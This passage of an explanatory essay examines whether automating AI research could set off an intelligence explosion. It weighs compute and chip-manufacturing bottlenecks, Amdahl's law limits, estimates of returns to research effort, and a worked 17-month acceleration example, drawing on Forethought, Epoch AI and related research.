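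But a route that needs little computing power can still bring only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already reaches 50% of the chips' peak performance, no amount of labour can more than double its speed. AI systems that write training data also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which agents quickly improve the parts of AI development that suit them, then slow down when the other parts become the bottleneck.

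After weighing all this, Forethought gave a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone would at some point bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a single year. It called the estimate very tentative.

### New chips and old delays

The ceiling rises when the company gets more chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.71, a hundred times the labour makes research 3.9 times as fast. If labour stayed at that level and the company's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, research would be 10.6 times as fast as at the start after one year and 26 times as fast after two. But if the compute needed for each useful experiment grew just as quickly, the company could run no more experiments than before, and research would stay 3.9 times as fast.

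AI progress depends on chips for more than experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from using more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, if the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace.

The agents need chips that could otherwise run their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. So a company that wants a hundred times the labour may have to give up some experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out those that run experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an acceleration.

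A company can quickly get some extra chips for research by diverting them from serving customers. Epoch AI's figures suggest that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Moving all $2.7 billion into research would have increased research computing by about two thirds, but Anthropic would have lost the revenue that helps pay for it. In ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers gave limited compute as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves.

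Companies can also rent or buy more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and that SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting can help one company within weeks, but it only reallocates existing chips, and the industry as a whole gets more computing power only if manufacturers make more chips.

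AI research needs chips for computing power, so the delays of chip making affect it too. Several researchers in Forethought's interviews expected companies with abundant AI labour to use it to get more computing power and design better chips. Agents could shorten the design work, but manufacturing the chips would still take months, and the company would then have to install them in data centres. Making many more chips than today's factories can produce would require new factories, which take years to build.

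Local opposition can delay or stop data centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. They count this opposition among the political and social barriers that could stop an acceleration even if it were technically possible.

If agents finished designing a much better AI chip today, researchers would have to wait at least half a year before running experiments on it. Until then, all the agents in the industry would have to share existing chips and those already in production.

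## How each improvement feeds the next round of research

The limits described so far apply to agents of fixed ability. But agents that do AI research help build better AI systems, which may then do more of the research. Engineers have used chips to design their successors for forty years, and the slow stages remain. Whether AI research is likely to go the same way depends on how a better AI system changes the next round of research.

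### A faster chip and a better model

If a new chip were twice as fast as the old one, a layout program that took a week would finish in three and a half days. But it would still do only layout, and the planners would take as long as ever to write the next specification. Design tools took over new stages, such as synthesis, only after people had written new programs for those stages. Faster chips made the programs practical to run, but people had to come up with the ideas behind them.

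A better AI model may write experiment code faster and interpret results that its predecessor misunderstood. Chan and colleagues contrast AI research with chip design because each advance in AI software speeds up a larger share of the next round of research. Once AI systems did all of the work, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

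The contrast is only partial, because people still do much of the work that gives models new abilities. For example, AI companies spend heavily on training data and practice environments for particular kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design future environments, which would make this work part of the feedback loop too.

In semiconductors, as in agriculture, ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. Companies had to hire more people to supply that effort, because chips did not supply it. Ord describes a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on,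 until computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Real chips could not do this, since each generation needs more labour and money than the last and the factory still takes months. But the example shows how much feedback chip progress lacked while people did the research, because their thinking did not speed up with the chips.

### A ceiling that moves

By Amdahl's law, the maximum overall speedup is 1 divided by the share of the original work that AI has not sped up. If that share falls from 40% to 20% and then to 10%, the maximum speedup rises from 2.5 times to 5 times and then to 10 times. In the 100-week project, it rose from 1.67 times to 5 times once agents also did the choosing and checking.

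The table shows the effect of agents that do their share of the work 100 times faster than people.

| Share of work the agents do | Overall speedup | Limit with infinitely fast agents |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | None |

Automating the first nine tenths of the work makes research about nine times as fast, and automating the last tenth multiplies that speed by another eleven. A company could therefore see only a moderate speedup from automating most of its research, then a much larger one from what looks like a small final step. If agents never learn to do the last few percent, research will stay close to the moderate speedup.

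These limits are strict because they assume that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models some substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61. With 10% of tasks left to people, unlimited AI labour could then raise total research effort about 370-fold instead of tenfold. So the importance of the last few percent of tasks depends partly on how much the research suffers when people do them slowly.

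The model also estimates how quickly the share of work left to people might shrink. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before an AI system fails at more than half of its attempts. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. If people started with 40% of the work, they would have 16% after one doubling and about 6% after two, which would raise the strict limit from 2.5 to about 16. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, although in the model more than half of that growth comes from extra computing power.

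This estimate treats a task as hard only if it takes a long time. But a researcher might choose a problem in an afternoon, and that choice could be harder to automate than a month of programming. The calculation also relies on just 96 tasks with measured human times. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks that METR tests. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and research may need both.

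### When agents do all the research

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion start at the bottom row of the table, with AI doing all the research. Economists usually describe research with an equation like this one, which Chan and colleagues use:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If it is 1, twice the labour brings twice the progress; below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

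growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and labour stays fixed, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate. To hold the growth rate steady, a company has to keep adding researchers, as chip companies did.

With full automation, better software adds the researchers. If AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E is proportional to A. Writing E = kA and putting it into the equation gives:

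growth rate = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. When r is above 1, every improvement in A raises the growth rate, because the growing workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. When r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and when it is below 1, growth slows.

Even if r is below 1, automation could bring a large speedup at first. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first number by the second to get the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than today's. After any initial jump, r would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down.

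Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three fields, using publications to track research labour. At their central estimates, which range from about 1.2 to 1.9, progress in all three fields would accelerate after full automation. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two include values below 1, and a separate estimate for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is 0.83.

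### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to show how fast progress could accelerate. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

At present, software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take:

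4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI software would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI takes over the last of the research, not now. The calculation is conservative in one way, since it starts from today's pace and leaves out any speedup from the millions of new researchers.

The result depends heavily on r. At the value here, about 1.39, progress accelerates enough to compress years into months. If r were 1.07, with β unchanged, it would still be above 1, but the acceleration would be much slower. Each doubling would take about 95% as long as the one before, and progress would need 47 doublings, or about seven years, to become ten times faster. Software would have to become more than 100 trillion times better in that time, so it might reach a physical limit first.

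The equation leaves out computing power for experiments, training data and the time that training runs take. Leaving out training time affects even the 17-month figure, because the later doublings take less time than a three-month training run. If nothing stopped the process, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months. Researchers could find some improvements without a long run, but to keep this pace they would have to find nearly all of the later ones that way.

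Limited computing power could change the conclusion. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if experiments account for about two thirds of the research input and their computing power stays fixed, r falls to a third of its estimated value. Even the estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63. Automation would speed up research at first, but the growth rate would then fall.

The effect of data is harder to quantify. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Models can already learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts, because software can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. Much of AI research gives similar feedback but biology often doesn't, so AI systems might improve very quickly at AI research while learning biology more slowly.

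### How far to trust r

Computing power grew quickly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied. Because some algorithms show their value only at large scale, part of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on the extra chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms keep raising capability as long as the supply of chips grows, but soon stop helping once that growth ends. An economist who looked only at the years of growth could easily and wrongly conclude that algorithms alone can sustain progress.

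Applying the equation to fully automated research also means extrapolating far beyond the conditions in which it has been tested. Economists have tested equations like this one in economies that grow by a few percent a year, while fully automated research could multiply the workforce by thousands in far less time. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately.

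Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training. They also account for increases in the number of researchers but not in their quality, although one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quantity could always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford.

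The scale used to measure progress affects how fast it appears to be. Princeton CITP based its argument for diminishing returns on the linear rise of chess programs' Elo ratings. But Ord notes that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has a natural scale for general intelligence, so economists often measure efficiency instead. Ord says this describes a "labour explosion" in the number of AI workers rather than an explosion in their intelligence.

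For these reasons, the estimates of r show that acceleration is plausible but can't show that it is likely. The 17-month calculation shows what would happen if r stayed near 1.4, and isn't a forecast.

### Accelerating before automation is complete

If AI research has to be 100% automated before it can keep accelerating, a single stage that is hard to automate could prevent explosive growth. Chip design would then be a very strong precedent against such growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using an economic model of innovation networks, in which progress in one field helps research in others. For example, better chips can run more automated AI researchers, and better AI software helps design chips.

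Links like these can let two fields keep accelerating when neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. If only software improved, its progress would slow down, because each 1% improvement would speed up software research by only 0.6%. But if both improve by 1%, research in each field speeds up by about 1.1%, so progress in both accelerates.

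Davidson and colleagues found that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough in both software and hardware research. People would always do some of the tasks, but their share would shrink fast enough that the limit these tasks place on progress would keep rising. Chan and colleagues note that this shows only what could happen in principle. The need for factories also delays the hardware half of the loop.

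*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion for software alone, with a fixed supply of chips and people. AI systems have to keep taking over new tasks, or the remaining human work will hold back progress. They also have to become more efficient at the tasks they already do, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other.

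Each condition has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When the model draws its inputs at random from the ranges in the literature, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. This 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from past data and the model ignores the computing power that experiments need. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of cases, so in this model the likelier obstacle is a shortage of AI labour rather than the human stages that held back chip design. But the result assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining tasks as smoothly as its time horizon grows, and someone who believes in the chip precedent would dispute that.

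Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points and, on rough estimates, requires researchers to double their effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point increase about doubles research productivity. That means productivity must rise by roughly 15% per point, and one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

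Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of February 2025. If AI gave researchers little help then and, as Anthropic's staff estimated, made them four times as productive by 2026, their productivity rose about 9% per point. With Kwa's lower estimate of 2.5 times, it rose about 6% per point. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

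These averages cover a period in which AI went from giving little help to writing most of Anthropic's code, so the newest models may add more per point. Chan and colleagues think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.
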